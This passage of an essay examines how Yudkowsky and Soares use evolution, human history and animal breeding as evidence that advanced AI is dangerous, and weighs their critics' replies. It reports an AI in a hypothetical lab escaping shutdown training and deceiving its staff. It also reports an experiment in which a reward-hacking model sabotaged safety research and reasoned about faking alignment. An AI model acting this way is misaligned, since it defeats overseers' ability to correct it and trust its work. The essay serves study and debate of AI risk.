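# How Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and human history as evidence that AI is dangerous

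## Evolution as an optimizer in Yudkowsky's early essays

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are AI researchers who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an immediate halt to developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any person. According to the book's *Media Kit*, Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares, its president, previously worked at Microsoft and Google.

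Nobody has a superintelligence to study, so Yudkowsky and Soares take much of their evidence from the past. They point to natural selection, which produced people who do not pursue reproduction for its own sake, to how quickly humans outstripped other apes, and to several lopsided conquests and failed engineering projects. Evolution is the oldest of these cases. Yudkowsky worked out its biology in three blog essays from November 2007. None of them mentions AI, and the inference from human wants to the goals of machines is a separate step.

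### Two searches without foresight

Yudkowsky treats natural selection as an optimization process, meaning any process, with or without a mind, that reliably finds rare outcomes scoring high on some measure. Organisms make copies of themselves that contain random errors. Most of the errors are harmful, but a few make the copy better at producing further copies. Those variants become more common, and the next round of errors starts from them. In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky makes fun of the "Evolution Fairy" that people unwittingly imagine looking over nature and picking out good ideas. Genes for a rattlesnake's rattle spread only if the rattle leads to more copies of those genes among rattlesnakes, however useful it may be to a passing hiker.

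Evolution cannot plan. Yudkowsky's example is the human retina, which is back to front. The light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves, which have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, leaving a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas the right way round. An engineer could fix the human eye by turning the cells around and rerouting the nerves at the same time. No single mutation does both, and an animal with half of the redesign would be blind, so its genes would disappear however good the finished eye would have been.

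Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, is also a search without foresight. A network's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce that error, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. These steps repeat, often millions of times. The slope only describes how the error changes close to the current parameters, so nothing steers training toward a redesign that would improve performance only after a long stretch of making it worse. Unlike natural selection, which relies on random mutations, gradient descent calculates the direction of each change and adjusts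 all the parameters together.

What such a process scores is its training target. In machine learning the training target is an error to reduce or a reward to increase. In natural selection it is inclusive genetic fitness: an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives in proportion to relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, give the standard condition for helping a relative, which goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. If an act costs the actor c offspring and brings a relative b offspring, and r is their relatedness, selection favors the act when

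br > c.

Yudkowsky's example in *An Alien God* is a gene that makes its bearer give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. If a unit is worth the same number of offspring to each brother, and their relatedness (r) is ½, the benefit to the gene is ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the loss is 1, so the gene can spread even though its bearer is worse off. If the brother gained only two units, the gene would break even. If the recipient were a half-brother (r = ¼), the benefit from three units would be only 0.75 and the gene would die out.

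Relatedness here depends on shared genetic variation within the breeding population, not on the overall share of DNA in common. A sister has a 50% chance of carrying any given variant that sets her sibling apart from other people. Chimpanzees share about 95% of a person's genes, but as Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), this does not count toward relatedness.

### Why people do not want fitness

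In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that organisms don't aim at fitness, even though fitness is all that evolution selects for. He borrows a term from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides and calls organisms adaptation-executers, meaning that they act on drives that helped their ancestors reproduce in the environment where those ancestors lived.

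Yudkowsky's main illustration is taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but taste buds have stayed the same. A scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, and people love it. Yudkowsky remarks that someone trying to maximize their reproductive fitness would not touch a cookie unless they were starving.

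Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself when its owner meets a flat-head screw. The screwdriver's purpose existed only in its designer's mind, and a taste bud does not even have a designer. Over many generations, ancestors who liked sugar ate and had children. They passed on a chemical sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more of the same food, but nothing in that mechanism refers to having children.

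Professional biologists can also mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's goal. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the mistake to a superficial likeness between two kinds of feedback. Selection raises fitness by feedback over generations, while some mechanisms in the brain steer toward a goal by feedback within a lifetime. They argue that behavior suits present conditions only to the extent that those conditions happen to resemble the past ones that shaped it.

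Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky discussed why selection did not produce creatures that simply want fitness. (The title refers to the many human desires, splinters of what was once a single criterion.) People have no instinctive aversion to condoms, he notes, and the brain does not check whether sex could lead to a child before delivering the pleasure. A creature that simply wanted fitness is possible in principle. It would eat even without hunger, because it would value reproduction and know that starving prevents it. It would have no taste for candy and no reason to invent contraception.

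He explains its absence by pointing out that brains learned from reward for millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences. A squirrel-like animal cannot work out that sugar eaten in autumn turns into fat, that the fat will carry it through the winter, and that it will then mate in spring and have young in summer. Genes that made sugar taste good spread because the taste comes immediately after eating, while the offspring come only at the end of that chain. The animal only has to learn where to find sweet things. Rewards for sex, nest-building, helping siblings and scaring off rivals accumulated in the same way.

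General reasoning evolved late in the human line, in brains that already had rewards for things like food, sex and status. Using the new ability to plan how to get these rewards took only a small change, so selection could make it. Replacing them with one explicit desire for fitness would have required several changes at once. The brain would have needed an inborn concept of fitness and inborn knowledge of what promotes it, and it would have had to lose the old drives. Yudkowsky says a human programmer would have seized the chance to rewrite the system this way. Selection can't rewrite whole systems, for the same reason it can't turn the retina around. Humans therefore kept pursuing the old rewards, and eventually used their reasoning to invent condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

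Yudkowsky writes that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that an agent that pursued it without detailed knowledge of biology would fail badly. He could have made a stronger argument. Wild and West wrote their 2026 paper because other biologists had proposed abandoning inclusive fitness, a proposal they trace to an error about which social effects to leave out when calculating it. If specialists still argue about how to calculate inclusive fitness, a hominid genome was unlikely to contain a usable version of the concept.

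This explanation is persuasive, but Yudkowsky reasons from well-understood limits of selection to an outcome he already knew, and he reports no test that could have come out the other way. He also says that selection might well produce true fitness maximizers given another billion years. So on his account, our lack of a drive to maximize fitness depends on where selection started and how long it ran, and does not follow merely from the fact that an optimizer made us.

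### How and why

Readers soon objected in the comments under *Adaptation-Executers*. One wrote that calling organisms adaptation-executers is like calling Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, an instruction-executer and denying that it maximizes anything. The reader argued that executing adaptations is *how* organisms behave, and maximizing expected fitness is *why*. On this view, an organism can maximize expected fitness and still do badly in a strange environment, because its expectations no longer fit, just as Deep Blue can lose a game and still be a chess player. The same reader doubted the condom example, since parents with fewer children can invest more in each.

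Other readers answered that Deep Blue calculates a value for each position and chooses its moves by that value, whereas animals make no such calculation about their descendants. They also complained that if a person who deliberately stays childless is still maximizing expected fitness, it is hard to see what behavior the theory rules out. One of them granted that the two explanations are compatible but said the distinction still matters to anyone interested in the organism itself. Once you know that a kick hurts, knowing the evolutionary reason why it hurts does not help you predict what the victim will do.

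Biology supports the objector more than this exchange suggests. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, report that for decades most biologists interested in design have agreed that selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximizing inclusive fitness. But this describes a pattern in behavior and leaves open what mechanism produces it. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, review a dispute that has run since the late 1980s between evolutionary psychologists, who study inherited mechanisms, and behavioral ecologists, who measure how well behavior serves reproduction. They conclude that most people on both sides accept that organisms have no general-purpose mechanism for maximizing fitness. Yudkowsky's argument needs this point, because a creature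 that merely acts as if it wanted fitness may stop doing so when its surroundings change, and we can't predict when from the pattern alone.

The reader's question about condoms was a fair empirical one. Stulp and colleagues criticize evolutionary psychologists for assuming that modern behavior lowers fitness instead of measuring whether it does, since small families might in principle leave more great-grandchildren. They cite a study by Goodman and colleagues that tested this with records of several generations in Sweden. The descendants of larger families did worse in education and social status, but limiting fertility still reduced long-run fitness, so Yudkowsky's example holds up, at least for Sweden.

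### Causes and resemblances

A year after these essays, Yudkowsky set out a standard for judging arguments from precedent while debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI might go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Their blog posts from late 2008 make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson reasoned from earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which he dated to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he treated machine intelligence as a possible next jump. Yudkowsky replied in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that putting self-improving AI in the same category as farming very nearly assumes the conclusion.

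Yudkowsky contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to reason that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. The other is to reason that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, and that Socrates has nerves and muscles of the relevant kind. The second method is the better guide to a case without precedent because it rests on how the molecules behave, so even someone who had never heard of a poisoning could use it.

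*Failure by Analogy* (2008), which Yudkowsky posted in the same week, turns this into a test of how shocked a person would be entitled to feel if a prediction failed. Great shock would be justified if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, but none would be if house prices fell after twenty years of rises. An alchemist in the essay coats lead with lemon glaze because gold is yellow, and the result is still lead. The Wright brothers had looked at birds, but they could explain to someone who had never seen one why wings that push air downward would lift their machine. Yudkowsky allows that analogy works for simple things, such as crossing a second river on a second log, but says that for complicated ones a single internal difference can cancel any number of similarities.

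The essay opens with people who had high hopes for neural networks because the networks resemble the brain. Yudkowsky says the resemblance goes no deeper than a "spiderwebby look". Neural networks trained by gradient descent have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, though he may still have been right that the resemblance was a poor reason for hope. An argument can fail his test and still have a true conclusion, and this applies to his own arguments as well as his critics'.

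Hanson rejected the contrast. In the first comment under *Failure by Analogy*, apparently his, he asks whether the advice amounts to more than "prefer better analogies". In the debate he argued that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions, which keep some features and drop the rest, and that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. Comparing a hammer to a mask by color and texture makes sense if you want to hang the hammer on a wall, but not if you want to know how much it will weigh in a toolbox. His own categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky's notion of optimization was largely his own and had no such record. Yudkowsky answered that even the hammer examples depend on an understanding of what causes what. Hanson had listed volume and mass as the things that make a tool hard to carry, but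 anyone who imagines packing a thin pin ten feet long can see that shape matters too.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the argument from evolution would have to show that the causes described in *Thou Art Godshatter* also operate in the training of neural networks (rewards came first, reasoning came later, and the whole was never redesigned). It is not enough that an optimization process produced both people and networks, since that could be a surface similarity. Hanson would want to see the idea of optimization succeed on other cases before trusting it on this one. Yudkowsky also wrote in the debate that his own method, reasoning from causes, yields only "loose, qualitative conclusions" about unprecedented things, and only where the support is lopsided.

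## Evolution selected for reproduction, but people want other things

Yudkowsky set out the inference from human wants to machine goals in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list from 2022 of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 16 is about the training target, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors very strictly for one simple thing, inclusive genetic fitness.
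2. People do not explicitly pursue fitness, and in surroundings unlike the ancestral ones they often act against it.
3. We know of no other search process that has produced a general intelligence.
4. There are also theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. A search with limited resources settles on the first designs that score well, and those designs do not have the score as their goal.
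5. So training an AI hard on an exact target does not by itself produce an AI that keeps pursuing that target in new situations.

In the 2022 text Yudkowsky writes that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", though evolution selected for it, and that this "is what happened in the only case we know about". He mentions theoretical reasons to expect the same result again but doesn't spell them out there. In point 17 he adds that nobody has a general method for putting a particular goal into a network, or for checking that it is there, because training only scores outward behavior.

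Many critics accept this narrow conclusion. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist tells an optimist that he has just disproved the idea that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. She replies that the idea sounds really dumb and that she hopes he can talk people out of it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a blog post that rejects nearly everything else about the comparison, grants that evolution shows such a mismatch is possible. Critics still dispute whether a single case makes a mismatch likely, and how bad it would be.

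In Chapter 4 of the 2025 book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who know that human taste buds reward energy-rich food. The aliens might predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people eat ice cream instead. Sucralose is a stranger case, because it satisfies a taste that evolved to find energy but provides no energy. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from an AI trained to win human approval. Given enough power, it might drug people so that they express happiness, or pursue some odd preference whose best fulfillment is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

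The claim in 2022 was that a mind does not end up wanting the target it was optimized for. The book adds that nobody can predict what it will want instead. The danger depends on this, since developers could plan around a substitute they foresaw. Davis's optimist thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilized people would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about the number of copies of their genes. That seems right for broad categories, but not for specifics such as sucralose. How reassuring it is depends on how much detail developers need to predict to make an AI safe.

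### How well people serve fitness

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell disputes the second premise. He argues that humans are among evolution's greatest successes when measured by reproduction. He compares a human population of nearly ten billion with a few million for other primates. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, has made a similar point.

Soares had already answered this kind of objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), where he separates two claims that he thinks people conflate. The first is that people do not literally optimize for fitness, which he hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness the way people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. He admits that the second is more debatable.

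Soares supports the first claim with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job for your genes more efficiently, while keeping you just as attractive to mates. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that anyone who hesitates is thinking about how many grandchildren they would have. In another, you could die now and have your atoms rebuilt into something that spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. A true fitness maximizer would consider this about the best offer possible. He also asks whether parents would object if their children moved to silicon and left their genomes behind.

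The silicon example is weaker than the other two. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection favors the spread of inherited traits, whatever carries them. If it favored copies of the DNA itself, animals would pack spare genomes into every cell, which they could do very easily, but they don't. So a parent who wants children who take after them wants something close to what selection favors. The offers about scenery and atoms do not depend on this point.

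Readers of Soares's essay also pointed out that sperm banks pay their donors, although a man whose goal was to spread his genes should be paying the bank. Another reader found that the banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and that their rules make it harder to find a partner, so the example is less decisive than it first appears.

Cannell and Soares can both be right, because Cannell is writing about results and Soares about motives. The population figures show that a mismatch in motives can last a long time without reducing reproductive success. They don't show what happens when people get better options. If people could upload their minds to computers, the number of human genes might fall to zero even if no one's desires had changed. One reader told Grace that our large population is a reason to expect AIs to be good at surviving, which is different from doing what their makers want.

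### Two training runs

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the inference from people to neural networks. The argument depends on treating modern humans as minds that were trained in one environment and then placed in another. Pope replies that nobody alive today was trained on the savanna. Each brain starts learning at birth from its own sensations and rewards, so a hunter-gatherer and a city dweller are two training runs of the same system on different data. On Pope's view, a child who grows up with ice cream likes it because eating it was rewarding, so the motive formed in the modern setting rather than failing to carry over from an earlier one.

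Pope blames the mismatch on the fact that selection works on the genome, which shapes the brain's learning process and reward circuits but cannot directly adjust what a person comes to value. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only change the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that does the thinking. During training, the network can also have a concept of what people want, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness.

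One reader replied that gradient descent doesn't have a separate set of values to adjust either. It makes whatever small changes improve the score, as blindly as selection does, so the reader expected similarly messy results. Pope answered that the important difference is the extra level, not whether the process is blind.

Pope is right that modern tastes did not come from putting an already trained mind in a new environment. But people inherit their taste receptors and reward circuits, which evolved in a world where sweetness meant energy and now also respond to sucralose. For these inherited parts, there was one long training run followed by a change of environment. So the example still shows that a reward signal can stop serving its purpose, which can also happen to the rewards that AI developers write. It is much weaker evidence about how rewards shape what a learner wants, which was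 the subject of point 16.

### Dogs, hens and tigers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also thinks powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written partly in response to *AGI Ruin*, he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until human abilities were far beyond their present level.

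Kaj Sotala (2023) argues, as his title puts it, that *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Davis's optimist makes a related point, that it is more natural to say farmers breed cows for milk than for fitness, even though the best milkers are the ones that reproduce. By the same standard, selection bred people to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and people do want many of those things. This makes humans look like a fairly successful product of their training, though it also lets us choose the list of targets after seeing the result.

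Selective breeding can also produce unexpected results. Davis's pessimist mentions an experiment in which researchers selected insects for small subpopulations. The insects ate each other's larvae instead of breeding less. In another case, selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbors lay fewer. The optimist says these results would surprise only a breeder who had not thought carefully about what the selection rewarded.

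After the book came out, Davis asked what MIRI's answer to Christiano was, and a MIRI staff member gave a personal answer, using tigers as an example. Tigers are bright orange because their prey are bad at telling orange from green. Selection for hiding from those prey produced a color that stands out to anyone with better color vision, and there was no pressure to correct it. The staff member argued that dog breeders at least start with a familiar animal, whereas AI developers don't know which traits their tests miss.

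Davis replied that developers can specify billions of examples of the behavior they want, whereas no one could breed a dog to speak English, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions that fit the examples. He also cited findings that models trained separately, even on different data, end up with similar internal representations. These findings count against chapter 4's suggestion that training an AI twice might produce different preferences each time. Another MIRI employee asked why the simplest solution should be a safe one. Davis said that he was criticizing an argument and did not think aligning a superintelligence would be easy.

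In *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another blogger responds to the book with the example of dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong oxytocin response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Even so, the blogger is not sure that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might replace us with ideal owners who loved it and played with it more than we do. Dogs have also never had the power to overrule their owners, and most pessimists would expect training to work under those conditions anyway.

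### The authors' own list of differences

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most important difference they know of between selection and gradient descent is how much information each can put into what it builds. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, each carrying two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text.

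They use this to explain why people are capable of real friendship. Our ancestors did better if others thought they were loyal and honest. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, and people had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simple solution. But a neural network has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can learn to look friendly in each situation without caring about anyone.

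*Human Values Are Contingent*, also part of the supplement, adds a guess about empathy. An ape can predict another ape by using its own brain as a model, but it then feels some of what it imagines the other feeling, which is why we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. A neural network has no body or humanlike brain to start from, so it has to learn about people from scratch, and it can learn to predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think an AI trained on puzzles and human text is much less likely than an alien species to develop kindness by itself.

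This is a good answer to anyone who expects AIs to become kind because humans did, but it is awkward for point 16. In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that readers would "rationalize" reasons why the human case does not carry over to gradient descent, such as that gradient descent "has less of an information bottleneck". Three years later, he and Soares called that the most important difference they knew of.

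If the difference matters that much, it also affects whether training can achieve its aim. Yudkowsky argued that we lack a drive for fitness partly because our ancestors had no concept of it. Networks can have the relevant concepts. The blogger who wrote about dogs remarks that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, can define inclusive genetic fitness very well and give a solid list of what people might want from a better dog. So the extra room that lets a network imitate friendship also removes one obstacle to giving it the goal its makers intended.

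Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that understanding a goal is different from wanting it, and the blogger agrees. But early humans don't support that reply, because they never understood fitness. Modern biologists understand it and mostly don't adopt it as their goal, but they learned about it after their reward circuits were in place. Overall, the differences weaken evolution as evidence that AI training will miss its target, though they strengthen the case against expecting kindness by default.

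### Whether strange motives are deadly

Will MacAskill, a philosopher, objected in a 2025 review of the book that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic, and that the comparison with evolution does not show that it would be. Developers can also do things that selection could not, such as testing a model in situations meant to expose bad behavior, or training it not to want power. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill misstates the chapter. Chapter 4 is indeed mainly about how hard it is to control, or even predict, what a trained AI will want. The claim that strange wants are dangerous is a further step in the argument. As AI Frontiers summarizes that step, an AI could destroy us for resources without any malice, much as people destroy the habitat of orangutans they bear no ill will. The book's conclusion needs both steps, so MacAskill's objection still needs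 an answer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have quite alien motives but questions whether this would make them unsafe. He thinks such AIs could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

Soares worries about a partial match because the best outcome by one standard tends to be far from the best by another. He thinks a small mismatch is likely to grow once an AI leaves training and starts optimizing in earnest. One reader thought this argument proved too much, because it implied that he would end up badly misaligned with a copy of himself who differed only in also valuing coffee at $40 a month.

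In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", so he does not require a perfect match between an AI's goals and ours. The disagreement is about how large a mismatch people could survive if the AI were far more powerful than they are. Evolution provides little evidence about that, because humans have not optimized anything to the limit and our genes are still here.

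### A test on a real model

Researchers can now test directly whether a model's motives match its training target. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early in a way that the scoring software counted as a pass. They then trained it with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

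The training rewarded nothing worse than cheating, but as the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on the researchers' other tests. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently.

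The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly count this as support. The developers wanted working code and the training rewarded passing tests, but the model also became willing to sabotage, which neither called for. Safety training then fixed the problem only in the kind of situation it covered. Their critics can answer that the model did learn what the training rewarded, and that changing the wording removed most of the damage, a remedy with no equivalent in natural selection. The researchers also created the conditions on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how common this is in ordinary training. Neither evolution nor dog breeding would have led anyone to expect this result. *Selective breeding as a better analogy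 for gradient descent* notes that a few recent rewards do not usually change a person's whole character.

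## Humans, chimpanzees and the sharp left turn

Chimpanzees use tools and learn from each other, but only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this gap that a mind's abilities can grow very quickly once it becomes general enough, and that its motives may not keep up. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote mainly about the speed of this growth, and in 2022 Soares combined the two points.

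### Brains that stayed the same

In his 2008 history of life, Yudkowsky distinguishes an optimization process from the things it produces. A cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation and selection that made it. Cats learn, but their learning never builds up because what each cat has learned disappears when it dies. A beaver can build a dam but could not figure out how to build a beehive. Humans can invent things of almost any kind, and speech and writing preserve the results for the next generation. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

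Humans invented things faster and faster, but their brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky calls the brain a protected level because it does all the inventing and none of its inventions have redesigned it. Even science and writing only give the same brain better instructions. An AI that understood its own code could rewrite the part that does the inventing, and each improvement would help it find the next. According to a summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky concluded that this process should either flatline or "FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely.

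One objection is that each improvement might be exponentially harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answered that selection on our ancestors was roughly constant, and that each step toward human intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer. He admitted that this was reasoning by analogy and good only for qualitative predictions. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a skeptic watching the first talking hominids expects nothing dramatic, because optimization has always taken millions of years. The believer replies that the first replicator had no precedent either. This is a fair warning against relying on past trends, but it doesn't show when a trend will break.

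### Why motives might not follow

The sharp left turn is Soares's name for the point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training while its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers want, does not extend as far. His argument in his 2022 essay does not rely on an AI improving itself. He points out that humans far outperform other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains. He has in mind an intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't.

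The Moon landing is his example of abilities extending in this way. Selection for ordinary survival and reproduction produced minds that could learn rocketry when they needed it, even though humans had never been selected for it. An AI might similarly master physics or bioengineering without being trained on its most impressive feats. But people did not adopt fitness as their goal, even once they could reason about it.

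Soares explains the difference by comparing good reasoning to an "attractor well". Very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as adding apples and adding coins both teach arithmetic. Training on almost anything difficult therefore pushes a mind toward the same methods. But these methods work for any goal, so learning them doesn't determine which goal the mind will have. Soares sees no similar well that pulls an AI toward the goal its makers intend.

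Points 21 and 22 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* make the same argument in terms of feedback. A mind's false beliefs make its predictions fail, and training corrects them, but there is no such feedback to correct a goal that fits the training examples and differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why a search can find it, and that alignment has no such core.

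Soares illustrates the result with an imaginary lab called OpenMind. The lab trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The staff also train them to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. Everything works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes much more capable. Some of its training still holds. For example, it still doesn't convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, because avoiding this mistake makes it better at everything. But its training to accept being shut down fails, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, and the AI is now clever enough to notice this and deceive the staff about it.

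This argument is stronger on why the world won't correct a bad goal than on why developers can't. OpenMind's staff corrected goals constantly, and the corrections worked as long as the staff could see the mistakes. Soares grants that people can foresee problems and adjust training, which natural selection could not do, but he doesn't give his reasons for thinking that current proposals will still fail. He says he is summarizing his position "instead of arguing for it".

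Point 15 of *AGI Ruin* adds that human behavior was still in line with reproductive fitness when people took up farming, which Yudkowsky puts about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. It diverged later, when contraception and much other new technology arrived in one quick burst, shortly before humans became "lethally" dangerous by the standards of natural selection. Many of the conditions that had kept behavior in line with fitness failed at about the same time. Developers may therefore learn little from a system's long record of good behavior about what a more capable system will do.

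Our ancestors' behavior changed late, but their motives had never been about fitness. Anyone able to inspect those motives could have seen the problem long before contraception. How well the example applies to AI depends partly on whether developers learn to inspect the motives of neural networks.

Soares also says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, though he only hopes he would recognize those thresholds. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would convince him, but too late to matter. He would not be impressed by a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this does not make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely than an enhanced squirrel to replace its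 hunger with a desire for fitness. He expects little new evidence before it is too late, and admits the inconvenient consequence that people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until then.

### Two updates a second

Pope replied in 2023 that the human jump came from culture, which passes on some of what each generation has learned. In most other species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits little besides genes.

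Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates.

Selection makes one update in the same period. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. The inputs are rough guesses, and counting updates is a crude way to measure progress. But even if people passed on only one part in a million, culture would be over a thousand times faster, so the conclusion does not depend on precise figures.

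On this account, human brains improved gradually, and the sudden change came when culture removed a bottleneck. Pope thinks AI training has no comparable bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running millions of small learners for a billion updates each and then deleting them all. OpenAI tuned its methods for GPT-4 partly on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would not produce a jump like the human one. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build an inner learner about a billion times more powerful than the process training it, and then leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other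 carmakers have nothing to learn.

Also in point 15, Yudkowsky answered in advance an objection about information bottlenecks, and his answer is relevant to Pope's argument. He thought readers who raised the objection were relying on examples in which no outer process had produced a general intelligence, and ignoring the only example in which one had. This doesn't refute Pope's argument, because Pope takes that example seriously and explains it by a cause that he thinks AI lacks. His objection is the right kind by Yudkowsky's own standard, which is that analogies must rest on shared causes.

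One of Pope's readers had a better reply, arguing that humans seem to have had at least two jumps in ability, and that culture might explain how modern behavior began but not why abilities jumped again once enough modern humans were together. If the second jump came from something general about human intelligence, we would have reason to worry about AI too.

Pope thought rapid gains could still happen if AIs did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave time for experiments. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. He was more worried about AIs choosing their own data, because repeated rounds of this could lead a system away from human values.

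### Ideas that build up

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes culture work. Byrnes divides progress into three parts: people come up with ideas and pass them on, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those. Pope's argument is about how much people can pass on, and language models already resemble us in that respect. Byrnes says the publicly available models of early 2025 did very little of the selecting and building. They could spot a mistake during a conversation but could not permanently remove it from what they had learned.

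Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. An AI can now do something similar with a proof checker, a program that tests whether a formal proof is correct. But no such program exists for law, military strategy or running a business. People in those fields rely on a sense of whether an idea is coherent, and this sense improves with practice.

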